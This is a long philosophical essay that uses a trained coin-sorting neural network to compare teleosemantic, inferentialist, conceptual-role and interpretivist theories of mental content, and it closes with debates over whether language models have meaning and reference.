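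Karen Neander instead derives a state's content from what the system that *produces* it has the function of responding to. Her main example is the toad, which will hunt a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise, like a worm. For Millikan, the toad's visual state represents food, because its digestive system needs food. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander argues that the state represents something with a certain shape and motion, because the toad's visual system evolved to detect these features and neuroscientists cite them to explain the toad's behaviour. By the same reasoning, K represents a reddish, shiny disc, so it is right about the plated coin even though the coin is steel. K would be wrong if the camera's green and blue sensors weakened, so that a nickel coin looked red and triggered it.

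### Training as selection

Training shaped the coin sorter somewhat as natural selection shapes organisms, since an algorithm kept changes to the weights that reduced errors. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) allows for functions that arise this way. On his account, a system has a *task function* if it produces some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and if a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised its tendency to do so. The sorter gets copper coins into the right bin even when they are worn or rotated, and it does so because of feedback during training. A state's content is whatever it correlates with, or corresponds to, that explains how the system performs its task. K's correlation with copper explains how copper reaches the copper bin, so Shea's account, like Millikan's, seems to favour "copper".

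But if the training photographs included no plated coins, every reddish coin in them was copper, and "put the copper coins here" fits the feedback no better than "put the reddish coins here". Brandom discusses a toy, adapted from the philosopher Elliott Sober, that raises a similar problem. Marbles go in at the top, and only those small enough to fit through the holes reach the bottom. If all the small marbles happen to be red, only red marbles get through. The toy still selects for size, because a small blue marble would have got through and a large red one would not.

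We can also ask what training would have done with a plated coin. If the engineers had tested the metal of every coin, they would have marked it "other", and the algorithm would have weakened K's response to it. Training would then have selected for copper, and K's response to a later plated coin would be wrong. If they had judged the coins by eye, they would have marked it "copper", so training would have selected for reddishness and K's response would be right.

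These two groups of engineers could end up with identical networks, like the two engineers who trained adding machines, because the algorithm receives only pixels and labels. This doesn't refute the theory, which was meant to make content depend on history, but it shows where Millikan and Neander disagree. If the engineers tested the metal, the coins' copper explains the labels, and their reddishness explains what the network could detect in the photographs. Training required both. Millikan's theory gives more weight to what made a response successful, and Neander's to what the system was responding to.

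A more serious worry is that an engineer who writes the label "copper" is expressing a judgement, so the earlier objection to standards that come from engineers' intentions applies here too. Millière and Buckner accept designers' intentions as a possible source of function for some artificial systems, but if K got its function this way, its content would be borrowed from the engineers' thoughts.

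One way to remove the engineers is to train the sorter with a gauge that measures each coin in the copper bin and sends back an error signal if its density is far from 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre. The sorter then learns from the consequences of what it does, without anyone labelling the coins. But the density of nickel is about 8.9, so a crude gauge would accept nickel coins as well, and training would favour any visible sign that the gauge will accept a coin. K would then have a function that no one's judgements had given it. Its content would be no less definite than the content the engineers gave it, but it might be "dense enough for the gauge" rather than "copper", as they wanted.

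The same question arises for language models. Millière and Buckner argue that learning to predict the next piece of a text strongly pushes a model to develop states that track grammar, since grammar affects which words come next. But such training doesn't seem to give any state the function of tracking metals, because it rewards the model as much for predicting a false sentence about copper in the training text as for predicting a true one. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can provide the missing function, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If human raters supply the feedback, though, they can reward only what they take to be accurate, so a convincing false answer may pass for a true one, as copper plating may pass for copper. What the later training selects for would then depend on how the raters check the answers.

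### A network with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. His body is destroyed, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson argued that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it doesn't mean what he meant by "house".

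A network can have a similar origin, because its weights start out random. If a small network has 10,000 weights, each with 256 equally likely values, the first random draw has one chance in 256^10,000, or roughly 10^24,082, of exactly matching the trained sorter's weights. The resulting "swamp sorter" would sort coins just as well and would contain a state physically identical to K.

The swamp sorter's state would carry the same information as K on the same belt. It would also pass or fail Fodor's conditions as K does, because those conditions concern only how the system would behave now. But the swamp sorter has no history of selection. On Millikan's and Neander's theories, its state therefore has no function and no content, so its response to a plated coin isn't a mistake, even though K's response to the same coin may be one.

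Many people find it hard to believe that only one of the two networks represents anything, since an engineer who inspected them would find the same circuits and predict the same behaviour. A teleosemanticist can reply that history matters in the same way for organs. If a lump of tissue formed by chance and didn't pump blood, it would not be a defective heart. She can also say that a representation helps to explain *why* the trained sorter does well, since it learned from its earlier errors, whereas the swamp sorter does well by luck. I find teleosemantics more convincing as an account of malfunction than of content, because the swamp sorter's luck explains only how it came to have its weights. From then on, it uses a sign of copper to find copper, as the trained sorter does.

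The theory has less implausible consequences for cases that could really occur. A copy of the trained sorter isn't a swamp sorter, because it has its weights as a result of the original's success. A network that engineers select as the best of a billion random ones isn't a swamp sorter either. Its weights arose by chance, as mutations do, but the engineers kept it because it sorted coins well. On Shea's account, even the swamp sorter would acquire functions quite quickly if it began to learn from feedback that stabilised its behaviour.

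If content depends on history, examining a network from the inside can't determine what its states mean, because any probe or intervention would give the same result in the trained sorter as in the swamp sorter. Someone who takes a teleosemantic view of K therefore needs the training records as well as the weights.

### Barn façades and the choice of a reference class

Brandom's main argument against resting everything on reliability, in *Articulating Reasons*, uses an example that Alvin Goldman made famous. A driver looks at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the county is full of façades that look like barns from the road, and any of them would have fooled him, so he is an unreliable judge of barns there. But façades may be rare in the rest of the state, which would make him reliable there, and common in the country as a whole, which would make him unreliable again.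 Brandom argues that the natural facts don't determine which of these areas matters.

The figures for K show the effect. Copper coins produce K 95% of the time and plated coins 90%, and nickel never does. The proportion of K's responses that are to copper then depends on where we count:

- On this belt, 990 copper coins for every 10 plated ones: about 99%.
- In this town, where forgers are busy, 100 copper coins for every 900 plated ones: about 10%.
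- In the country, 900 copper coins for every 100 plated ones: about 90%.

K and the coin under the camera have not changed. For Brandom, someone who calls K a reliable sign of copper is endorsing an inference from K to copper, and has already chosen the setting in which she would draw it.

Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, argues that this argument, used as an objection to theories of knowledge, does not undermine an account on which noninferential knowledge consists in tracking the truth, if tracking is understood in terms of conditional probabilities. For the sorter, one natural way to apply this is to compare the probability of K when the coin is copper with its probability when the coin isn't. The first probability is 95% in every setting, but the second depends on which other coins are present. If ten of every thousand coins that aren't copper are plated and the rest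 are nickel, they produce K less than 1% of the time. If all of them are plated, they produce it 90% of the time. So in this example conditional probabilities remove one source of variation, but the result can still depend on which setting we choose.

The barn argument also concerns whether the driver *knows* that he sees a barn. He has the concept of a barn and a true belief about one. The argument counts against a theory of content only if that theory makes content depend on reliability, as Dretske's original theory does. Teleosemantics has a better answer because it ties content to the setting in which selection took place. The training coins fix that setting for the sorter, so K keeps its meaning even if someone ships the sorter to a town full of forgers. Brandom could reply that we may describe the training coins as copper or as reddish, but that is the disjunction problem again, and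 the barns add nothing to it.

### Millikan and Brandom

Millikan has compared her position with Brandom's and traces both to Sellars and Wittgenstein. Sellars explained a word's meaning by its role, but he also held that sentences, as physical things, can *picture* the world, roughly as a map's markings correspond to streets. Millikan thinks she takes picturing more seriously than Brandom does. On her view, even K belongs to a simple system of correspondences, in which K at 10.03 corresponds to copper under the camera at 10.03, and K a minute later corresponds to copper there at 10.04. She acknowledges that Brandom follows Sellars more closely in deriving the norms of language from social practice, though she finds hints in Sellars that these norms might come from evolution.

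Despite this difference, Millikan thinks she and Brandom agree on an important point, that nothing represents without a function or an attitude. Neither philosopher would accept that K means copper merely because the two are correlated. As Brandom notes, they also both deny that thinkers always know the contents of their own thoughts.

Brandom calls Millikan's theory a "tour de force" and doesn't try to refute it. He argues that philosophers can use norms to explain content without first explaining norms in other terms. He compares the suspicion of norms to empiricists' earlier suspicion of necessity and possibility. The empiricists demanded that philosophers either define these notions in plainer descriptive terms or do without them. But calling a rod rigid already commits a person to a claim about what would happen if someone tried to bend it, so there was no purely descriptive vocabulary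 to use as the standard. Similarly, a person can't use "copper" unless she can tell some correct uses and inferences from incorrect ones. Anyone who understands descriptions therefore already has the abilities needed to understand talk of correctness.

This is a good defence of Brandom's right to begin with norms, although he says he is only sketching the argument about necessity. It doesn't show that Millikan's explanation fails, because a notion that doesn't need a reduction to be respectable may still have one, as "water" did before anyone knew about hydrogen. Brandom accepts that the two approaches may be compatible, and he suspects that Millikan may end up relying on social facts that go well beyond biology.

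Brandom and Millikan still disagree about what it takes for there to be norms of the relevant kind. For Brandom, there were no commitments until creatures began to hold one another to them. A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts are for, but it hasn't broken a commitment. K's response to the plated coin is a failure in the same sense, and if conceptual content requires responsibility, no amount of selection will produce such content. Millikan can reply that Brandom needs to justify this requirement, since a false belief and a failing heart might have different functions but fall short of the same kind of norm.

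*Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature* considers whether a naturalistic theory of representation in animals could fit inside a normative account of concepts. This combination would suit the coin sorter, because a theory like Millikan's would explain how K can be wrong about a coin, and one like Brandom's would explain what the engineers are thinking when they call it copper.

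### From representing copper to having the concept

Suppose that the engineers tested every training coin and that Millikan is right, so that K represents copper. K may still lack the content of the judgment "this is copper". Copper is the element with atomic number 29, so no training set could contain a coin that was one and not the other, and selection for responding to copper is also selection for responding to element 29. But if the collector has never heard of atomic numbers, she can judge that a coin is copper without judging that it is element 29. Two conceptual contents can therefore differ even if they necessarily pick out the same things.

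The sorter also has no state that uses K to represent that a coin is not copper, or that the next coin will be copper. For Brandom, part of the content of "green" is that whatever is green is not red. K could have the function of indicating copper even if no state of the sorter were related to K as "red" is to "green".

Fodor explains a symbol's content before its use in judgements, so he would deny that these relations give K its content. On his view, thinkers can combine a symbol that already means copper with other symbols, as they combine words, to think that the coin is not copper or that copper conducts. The symbol has its meaning before thinkers use it in inference. This answers Brandom for systems that have such symbols. To apply the answer to the sorter, someone would first have to show that K can be part of other representations, and nothing in the example suggests that it can.

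Like Brandom, Millikan gives incompatibility a role. She holds that people test their concepts by checking whether judgements they reach in different ways agree. The collector can identify copper by its colour, its density and its response to a magnet, and if the results conflict, she has reason to think she has made a mistake or confused two metals. A sorter with a scale and a magnet could have states whose function is to detect such conflicts and withdraw K when they arise. It would then treat copper as incompatible with being magnetic, in a functional sense of "treat". Brandom takes incompatibility to be part of what gives a claim its content, while for Millikan it helps a thinker find out whether her concept picks out anything.

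On Dretske's 1981 definition, K carries information but doesn't yet represent anything, because information in his sense cannot be false. Asymmetrical dependence would make K a representation if there were a definite answer to whether K meets its conditions, but in the coin sorter there doesn't seem to be one. Teleosemantics does make K a representation that can be wrong, but whether K represents copper or a reddish surface depends on how the engineers checked the coins and on whether Millikan or Neander is right about whose function matters. None of the three theories gives K conceptual content by itself, because none requires K to combine with other states or to lead from one judgement to another. A naturalist who wants to account for conceptual content without Brandom's norms also has to explain how K interacts with the sorter's other states.

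## Derive the content from causal role, without norms

Suppose the engineers build the coin sorter into a larger network that has also learned from text about metals and coins. K now affects other states as well as the arm. When K occurs, a state that the engineers label "conducts electricity" almost always follows. A state that they label "brings luck" also follows quite often, because much of the text was about lucky pennies. According to *conceptual role semantics*, K gets its content from connections like these. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* says that, on the many versions of this view, meaning is found in how people or systems use a thing, not in what it is made of or what accompanies it. Brandom's theory belongs to the same family, since it also explains content by role in inference. His closest rivals explain content by causal inferential role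 alone, without norms.

### Harman on thinking and calculating

Gilbert Harman, whose argument about moral facts gave Brandom his model of a global debunker, also developed a theory of content that a debunker could use. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) starts from the slogan that meaning is use, but he distinguishes using symbols to calculate from using them to communicate. Someone adding a column of figures uses numerals to calculate, and she uses them to communicate only when she tells someone the total. Harman thinks the use in calculation is basic. On his view, concepts are like symbols in an inner language, and they get their content from their role in perception, reasoning and decisions about how to act. Public words then get their meaning from the thoughts they express, an order of explanation that Brandom reverses.

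In Harman's theory, concepts have roles but whole beliefs usually don't. Hardly anyone has ever believed that they bathed in Coca-Cola, so that belief has no regular use, but its concepts do. K would therefore need to contribute to many states of the network, as the word "copper" contributes to many sentences.

Harman explains logical relations by dispositions. If P and R immediately imply Q for a person, then whenever she accepts P and R and considers Q, she is strongly disposed to accept Q, unless she gives up P or R. If two thoughts are immediately inconsistent for her, she is strongly disposed not to accept both. A concept N then expresses negation if it turns any thought P into a thought N(P) that meets three conditions:

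- N(P) is obviously inconsistent with P.
- Anything else that is obviously inconsistent with P immediately implies N(P).
- Anything that is obviously inconsistent with N(P) immediately implies P.

This gives Harman a causal counterpart to Brandom's incompatibility. Other factors can override a disposition, so someone may keep two beliefs she knows are inconsistent because she sees no good way to choose between them.

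But Harman's dispositions don't pick out inconsistency alone. Scott Soames pointed out to him that people are also strongly disposed not to accept both a claim and "I do not believe that claim", although both could be true. Harman therefore claims at most that his conditions are necessary. Brandom's definition seems to have a similar problem, since a person who is committed to a claim is hardly entitled to say that she doesn't believe it.

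### Copper that brings luck

Does K's step to "conducts electricity" fix its meaning, or its step to "brings luck"? How often K leads to each state can't settle this. If the network moved from K to luck 99 times in a hundred and to conductivity only 90 times, the first step would still look like a superstition and the second like something it had learned about copper. If both steps contribute to K's content, a network without the superstition has no state with the same content as K. Fodor and Lepore made this problem, which they discussed in *Holism* (1992), one of the best-known objections to conceptual role semantics. It goes roughly as follows:

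1. A state's causal inferential role fixes its content.
2. No principle separates the transitions that contribute to content from those that only reflect what the system happens to believe.
3. So all of a state's transitions contribute to its content.
4. No two systems have all the same transitions.
5. So no two systems have states with the same content.

If the conclusion were true, the collector and the dealer could never disagree about whether a coin is copper, because each would mean something different by the word. The collector couldn't even change her mind about whether copper is lucky, since giving up the belief would give her a new concept. Psychologists also couldn't generalise that people who want copper usually keep coins they believe to be copper, because no two people would share that belief. Fodor therefore rejected the first premise and explained each symbol's content separately,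 by asymmetrical dependence.

Some supporters of conceptual role semantics accept the third step. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, identifies an expression's meaning with its role in the complete system of expressions. Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls the problem the crucial question for the theory. He considers two people, only one of whom is prepared to infer "dangerous" from "tiger". They may still have the same concept, but Block asks whether they would if only one of them were prepared to infer "animal".

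Block objects that the natural answer, counting only inferences that are true by definition, leaves too few inferences to tell some meanings apart. The steps from "cat" to "animal" and from "dog" to "animal" may both be true by definition, but if only those steps counted, "cat" and "dog" would mean the same. Likewise, if only the step to "is metal" counted, K would mean the same as a state for nickel.

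### Similar roles instead of identical ones

Block suggests asking how similar two states are in meaning, along several dimensions, rather than whether they mean exactly the same thing. Decision theorists similarly replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. On Block's proposal, the collector's concept of copper could be similar enough to the dealer's for them to disagree about a coin.

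This needs a way to measure similarity. Suppose K has ten transitions, and two other networks each have a state that shares nine of them. The first state lacks the transition to "brings luck", and the second lacks the transition to "is metal". Counting transitions makes both states 90% similar to K, but the second surely differs more in meaning. A better measure would give some transitions more weight, and we would again need a principle for choosing which ones. Counting also assumes that we can tell when transitions in two networks lead to the same state. But on this theory, "is metal" gets its content from its own role, which also differs between the networks.

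Paul Churchland's *state-space semantics* is a way to compare networks without first identifying their states. He treats a layer of *n* units as a space with *n* dimensions. Each pattern of activation is a point in that space, with each unit's activation as one coordinate. Training moves the points for things of one kind closer together, and a concept corresponds to a region around a typical point, or *prototype*. A point's position matters causally because the next layer responds to nearby points in similar ways.

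Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could compare two such spaces. If each axis stands for a property such as redness, the theory assumes some of the content it should explain. If the axes are just units, a layer with two units and a layer with three have no positions in common. Churchland replied in 1998 that we can compare the distances between points instead of their coordinates, using a technique that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had developed. Suppose two networks have these prototypes:

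| Prototype | Network A (two units) | Network B (three units) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Bronze | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Nickel | (3, 4) | (1, 5, 4) |

The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. In both networks, copper is 3 units from bronze and 5 from nickel, and bronze is 4 from nickel. The three points form the same triangle in both spaces, although one space has an extra dimension.

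The technique answers the objection about axes, and it makes the effect of a superstition small instead of total. A belief in lucky copper might move the copper prototype slightly towards horseshoes. But the geometry doesn't show that the superstition is a mistake. Nor does it show that the points concern metals, because a network that classifies birdsong could have three prototypes at the same distances. Block quotes Fred Dretske's criticism of Paul and Patricia Churchland. Dretske said that turning the crank faster doesn't make ice cream unless someone has put in cream, and that the cream in a cognitive system is the relation of its elements to external situations.

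### Reference as a second factor

Block answers Dretske by adding an external component to conceptual role. On his *two-factor theory*, conceptual role is the internal component of meaning, and the external component relates the state to what it refers to. He leaves open which theory explains the external component, so a causal theory like those Dretske and Fodor defended could explain it.

For the internal component, he separates conceptual role from the rest of what a state does. Herring affect many things, including the creatures they eat and the penguins they may amuse, but their culinary role includes only what bears on human dining. Similarly, K may warm the chip it runs on, but only its effects on inference and decision belong to its conceptual role. To express "if the coin is copper, it is metal", for instance, a state would need roughly these tendencies, which Block illustrates with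 a cat called Felix:

- Together with the state for "it is copper", it tends to produce the state for "it is metal".
- Together with "it is not metal", it tends to prevent "it is copper" and to produce "it is not copper".
- Together with the question whether the coin is metal, it tends to start a search for "it is copper".

The labels are only for the reader's convenience. Block insists that the theory must describe these roles without mentioning what the states mean, and admits that this is daunting. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997), he adds that a role includes the effects a state would have had in other circumstances as well as its actual effects.

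Block separates the two factors partly because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like Earth except that a different substance, XYZ, fills its lakes. A man on Earth whose trousers are on fire jumps into a swimming pool because he thinks water puts out fires. His physical duplicate on Twin Earth does the same. Their thoughts have the same conceptual role, which explains why both men jump, but one thought is about water and the other is about XYZ.

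If the superstitious collector and the sceptical dealer both refer to copper, they can disagree about a coin even though their concepts have different roles. But shared reference doesn't distinguish judging that a coin is copper from judging that it is element 29. On Block's theory, only conceptual role can explain that difference, so we still have to say which transitions matter.

Fodor and Lepore also asked what makes the two factors match. If they are independent, a state could have the inferential role of "copper" but refer to nickel, and it is unclear what that state would mean. Block holds that a state's role determines what it refers to in each setting, as the rule for "I" picks out whoever is speaking. For K, the rule might pick out whatever metal usually produces K, but "usually" would then have to exclude plated steel, which raises the disjunction problem again.

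Harman avoids having two factors by including things in the world in a concept's role. A concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red things. Block calls such roles "long-armed" and his own, which stop at the skin, "short-armed". Block tests Harman's view with an astronaut who splashes down on Twin Earth and radios home that she is surrounded by water. Her word is now causally connected to XYZ, so her message might seem to be true. Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, and explains this by appealing to the context in which she normally uses the word. Harman also includes a word's role in the minds of experts, to explain how someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms. Block suspects that these additions are really a theory of reference, in which case he and Harman disagree only about words.

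### A core of basic inferences

In *The Components of Content* (1995), David Chalmers rejected the common view that the internal component can't be true or false by itself. In his 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, he tries to find a principle that separates the inferences that fix a concept's content from those that don't, contrary to the second premise of the holism argument, that no such principle exists. He argues that the inferences that fix content are *a priori*, meaning that a thinker can justify them without evidence from experience. The concept "bachelor" is therefore fixed partly by the inference to "unmarried", but not by the inference to "untidy", however many people make it.

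Rudolf Carnap would have looked for the core for "horse" by describing cases to a speaker, or showing her pictures, and asking whether each contained a horse. The engineers could try this with the larger network by describing a metal with atomic number 29 that has never brought anyone luck. If K still occurs, luck isn't part of its core. They could then describe the same metal in an imaginary world where it doesn't conduct. If K still occurs, conductivity isn't part of the core either. That result would be plausible, since people had copper long before they knew about electricity. Neither transition would then fix K's meaning, even though the one to conductivity reflects a discovery and the one to luck is superstition. For Brandom, by contrast, the good inference to conductivity contributes to the content of "copper".

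Carnap's test presupposes the meanings of the words in the descriptions. Chalmers therefore divides concepts into two tiers. A small group of basic concepts gets its content in some other way, and the rest get theirs from a priori inferences that connect them with concepts lower down. He mentions a theory like Karen Neander's as one way to explain the content of perception, which could supply "reddish, shiny disc" for the sorter. However, he doubts that natural science can explain all the basic concepts, because he thinks some depend on direct acquaintance with conscious experience. If he is right, a machine without experience might lack all the basic concepts.

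The two tiers also give Chalmers a reply to Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. He defines addition in terms of integers and *successor*, the next whole number. Writing S(y) for the successor of y, the usual definition is:

- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Quus breaks the second rule as soon as one of the numbers reaches 57, so someone who accepts these rules means plus, even if she can only add small numbers. But the sceptic can ask the same question about "successor". Chalmers suggests that thinkers might be intellectually acquainted with concepts like this, or that a distinctive role in inference might fix them. The first answer seems unavailable to a naturalist, and the second still needs a reply to the original puzzle.

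A naturalist also needs to identify the core without using the notion of justification. Chalmers considers three psychological marks of an a priori inference. The first comes from Christopher Peacocke: the inference is *primitively compelling*, meaning that a thinker finds it compelling without relying on anything else. In a network, this might be a transition that doesn't pass through other states. But K could lead directly to luck because "lucky penny" occurred often in the training text, and reach conductivity only through "is metal". The second mark, which Chalmers associates with Quine, is that the thinker would never give up the inference, but people can also be very reluctant to give up superstitions. The third is a distinctive conscious feeling, which helps only if the network is conscious. Chalmers grants that all three marks may be imperfect, and he regards the lack of a non-circular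 way to pick out the core as the most serious objection to his view.

### Whether idealising away errors brings norms back

If K's actual transitions include bad ones, a theorist may want to base its content on the transitions it would have under better conditions. Block asks whether conceptual roles should be ideal or reflect what people actually do, but doesn't decide. Ideal roles can differ greatly from how people think. Harman calculates that someone who revised her degrees of belief strictly by the rules of probability would need to track about a billion conditional probabilities for thirty pieces of evidence. Actual roles include fallacies, such as the gambler's belief that a fair coin is due to land tails after landing heads five times.

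Some idealisations aren't normative. A physicist who calculates how a ball would roll without friction doesn't think that balls ought to roll that way. The engineers could similarly remove the noise from the camera or give the network more time to settle, and describe both changes without using the word "copper". But this would remove only mistakes caused by noise or haste. The network learned to associate copper with luck from its training text, so the association would probably survive. To remove it, the engineers would have to specify conditions in which the network reasons *well*, and they could no longer claim that their description was purely causal.

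Chalmers describes a standard proposal that needs no ideal conditions. A concept has whatever content makes the inferences involving it as truth-preserving as possible (that is, they lead from truths to truths). Fallacious inferences then count as mistakes because they don't preserve truth under the content that best fits the other inferences. Suppose that the other states in the network already have content, that only copper coins pass a certain density test, and that nothing brings luck. The table shows which transitions would preserve truth under each of three candidate contents for K.

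| Transition | "copper" | "copper or copper-plated steel" | "copper that brings luck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes the density test → K | yes | yes | **no** |
| K → conducts electricity | yes | yes | yes |
| K → a magnet won't attract it | yes | **no** | yes |
| K → brings luck | **no** | **no** | yes |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The proposal rules out the disjunctive content, but "copper that brings luck" scores as well as "copper" and makes the superstition correct. Steps *from* K favour narrow contents, since more follows from a content with more conditions, while steps *to* K favour wide ones. If the network also had a chemical test that only copper passes, "copper" would score four and "copper that brings luck" three. A theorist could also break the tie by choosing the more natural content, as Lewis would, or by counting only core inferences, as Chalmers does.

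This procedure doesn't imply that the network ought to reason differently. It uses truth as a standard, but Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss deny that a standard of truth creates an obligation. The naturalist can therefore explain some errors without norms, provided the system has enough good transitions for the bad ones to stand out. The original coin sorter has too few, because K leads only to the arm.

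Chalmers also argues against starting with norms. What a person *ought* to infer from a judgement plausibly depends on the judgement's content, so norms of inference can't give it that content. This resembles Shapiro's suggestion that speakers incur commitments because of what their sentences mean. A disposition to infer needn't depend on content, because more basic facts about a person's psychology could explain it. Chalmers recognises that Brandom would reject the first step, since Brandom thinks that normative statuses needn't presuppose content. Chalmers says he isn't sure he understands that view well.

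### Rationality as a guide for interpreters

Interpretivists hold that a state has the content that the best interpretation of the whole system gives it, and that the best interpretation is usually the one that makes the system's behaviour most rational. Donald Davidson's interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and coherent. David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), imagined knowing all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked which beliefs, desires and meanings would best fit those facts, given some general principles about persons. Daniel Dennett recommended predicting a system's behaviour by working out what it would be rational for it to do. He thought that if this strategy reliably succeeds, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs.

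On all three views, the interpreter uses standards of rationality to assign content, but the system need not be bound by them. A detective may work out a burglar's route by assuming that the burglar sensibly avoided the cameras, though the burglar had no duty to avoid them. An engineer could likewise hold that K means copper because this makes the best sense of the network's transitions, without thinking that the network broke a commitment by linking copper with luck. Brandom needs more, because in *scorekeeping* the commitments that give a claim its content are the speaker's own.

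Whether interpretivism avoids norms entirely depends on what "rational" means. If it means conforming to the mathematics of probability and decision, an interpreter can describe how closely a system conforms without evaluating it. If it means believing what there is good reason to believe, facts about good reasons help determine content, although nobody has to hold the system responsible for following those reasons. Davidson thought standards of rationality have no counterpart in physics, and he didn't expect to reduce talk of beliefs to physical terms. A naturalist who wants a full reduction therefore can't adopt his account unchanged.

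Interpretivism may also seem circular, since it explains thoughts by appeal to an interpreter who needs thoughts of her own. Interpretivists can answer that the best interpretation exists whether or not anyone produces it, just as a lock has a combination even if nobody knows it.

A harder problem is that several interpretations can be equally good. "It believes the coin is copper and wants copper in this bin" makes sense of every movement of the original sorter's arm, and so does "it believes the coin is reddish and wants reddish coins in this bin". Chalmers thinks such problems helped bring work on naturalising content almost to a halt in the mid-1990s. He credits two-tiered theories with reviving it recently. Robbie Williams, for example, accepts Neander's account of perception and adds an interpretivist account of other thoughts, so the interpreter starts with some contents already fixed.

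### Meaning without reference in language models

A language model has far more transitions than the coin sorter, but a model trained only on text has never received a camera image of a coin. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people's messages. Even if it used "coconut" perfectly in conversation, it couldn't pick out a coconut.

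Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that this assumes reference determines meaning. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although the first has no obvious referent and the second can't have one. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass. They know roughly that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from the relations among a system's internal states. On this view, nobody can tell what a model's states mean from its training data or architecture alone.

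They argue that a model could learn these relations from text because human thought produced the text, much as the moon's movements can reveal the law of gravity that produced them. They cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour. They don't claim that models have fully human concepts. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which enriches an existing meaning when added, as the discovery that water is H₂O enriched the concept of water.

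The stamp example shows that nobody needs a list of a word's referents in order to understand it. It doesn't show that a whole system could have content without referring to anything. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts appropriately with the symbols for "true" and "false". Suppose a network has two states, *a* and *b*, and a way of combining them, *g*, that works like this:

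- *g*(*a*, *a*) = *a*
- *g*(*a*, *b*) = *b*
- *g*(*b*, *a*) = *b*
- *g*(*b*, *b*) = *b*

If *a* means "true" and *b* means "false", *g* means "and", but if the meanings of *a* and *b* are swapped, *g* means "or". The relations among the three are the same in both cases, so something else must determine which interpretation is correct, such as whether the network acts on a sentence when it pairs that sentence with *a* or with *b*. A system as rich as a language model may allow fewer such alternatives, but its size doesn't guarantee that only one remains.

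The debate has since expanded. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists the appeal to conceptual role as one of three replies to sceptics. Another is that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text, and the third is that researchers should settle the matter by studying models' internal representations. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics*, identifies five positions:

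- Models have only syntax, as John Searle and Bender and Koller hold.
- They have *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations among expressions, but not reference. Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill here.
- They also have reference, because the structure of their internal states matches the structure of what the words are about.
- They also have reference, but get it from a chain of communication that leads back to earlier speakers, as someone today can refer to Aristotle.
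- Only chatbots have reference, because they learn from human feedback.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, on which both internal structure and external links can supply reference. Colour words may get their reference mainly from structure, and names mainly from communication. He argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a language model that already works so well that training on feedback changes none of its weights. On that view, the chatbot would refer and the original model would not, even though they are identical, and the same would be true of all their copies. He finds this absurd. A teleosemanticist who has accepted that the trained sorter and the swamp sorter differ in content will be less troubled by it.

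Søgaard bases his case for reference through structure on alignment. Researchers can match the word spaces of two languages well enough to extract a bilingual dictionary without supplying any known translations, and can also map language models' spaces onto those of image models. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among words. But two sets of purely verbal relations could match if speakers of both languages talk about similar things in similar ways. The match with image models is better evidence, but it connects the language model to another representation, not to the coins themselves. Søgaard accepts this limit and calls the result *weak* reference.

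Max Newman raised a more general objection to structural accounts in 1928. If any relation will do, any collection of the right number of things can have a given structure, so sharing that structure barely constrains what a state represents. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance in a language model is fixed, and that some relations in its space correspond to recognisable ones, such as distance in time or being a kind of something. This makes a match far from trivial. But fixing the measure inside the model doesn't determine which relation in the world it should match, and the people who recognise a relation already have the concept of it. Training or causal links to the world might pick out the right relation, but structure alone would then not be enough.

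Søgaard also cites models' success on tests of entailment and synonymy as evidence for inferential semantics. Harman and Brandom could both accept these results, since Søgaard's classification doesn't distinguish between what a model tends to infer and what its claims would justify. The results are also weak evidence about causal role. A model could answer "yes" when asked whether copper conducts electricity without having a state like K that leads both to that answer and to the other conclusions that follow from a coin's being copper. Researchers can look for such a state more directly by editing one fact in a model and checking whether related answers change.

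## Check that the state causes behaviour because of its content

Suppose one of these theories is right and K means that the coin is copper. K also moves the arm, but it doesn't follow that K moves the arm *because* it has that meaning. An engineer who knows K's activations and the weights after it can calculate where the coin will go without having heard of copper, so it is unclear what K's content is left to explain.

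Fred Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would still have broken if they had meant something else or nothing. Anyone who agrees with the debunker that causes alone explain behaviour will suspect that K's content likewise has no effect on what the network does.

### Davidson: reasons as causes under another description

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A collector who wants copper coins has a reason to buy one, but she may buy it only to please the dealer. Davidson argued that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to act.

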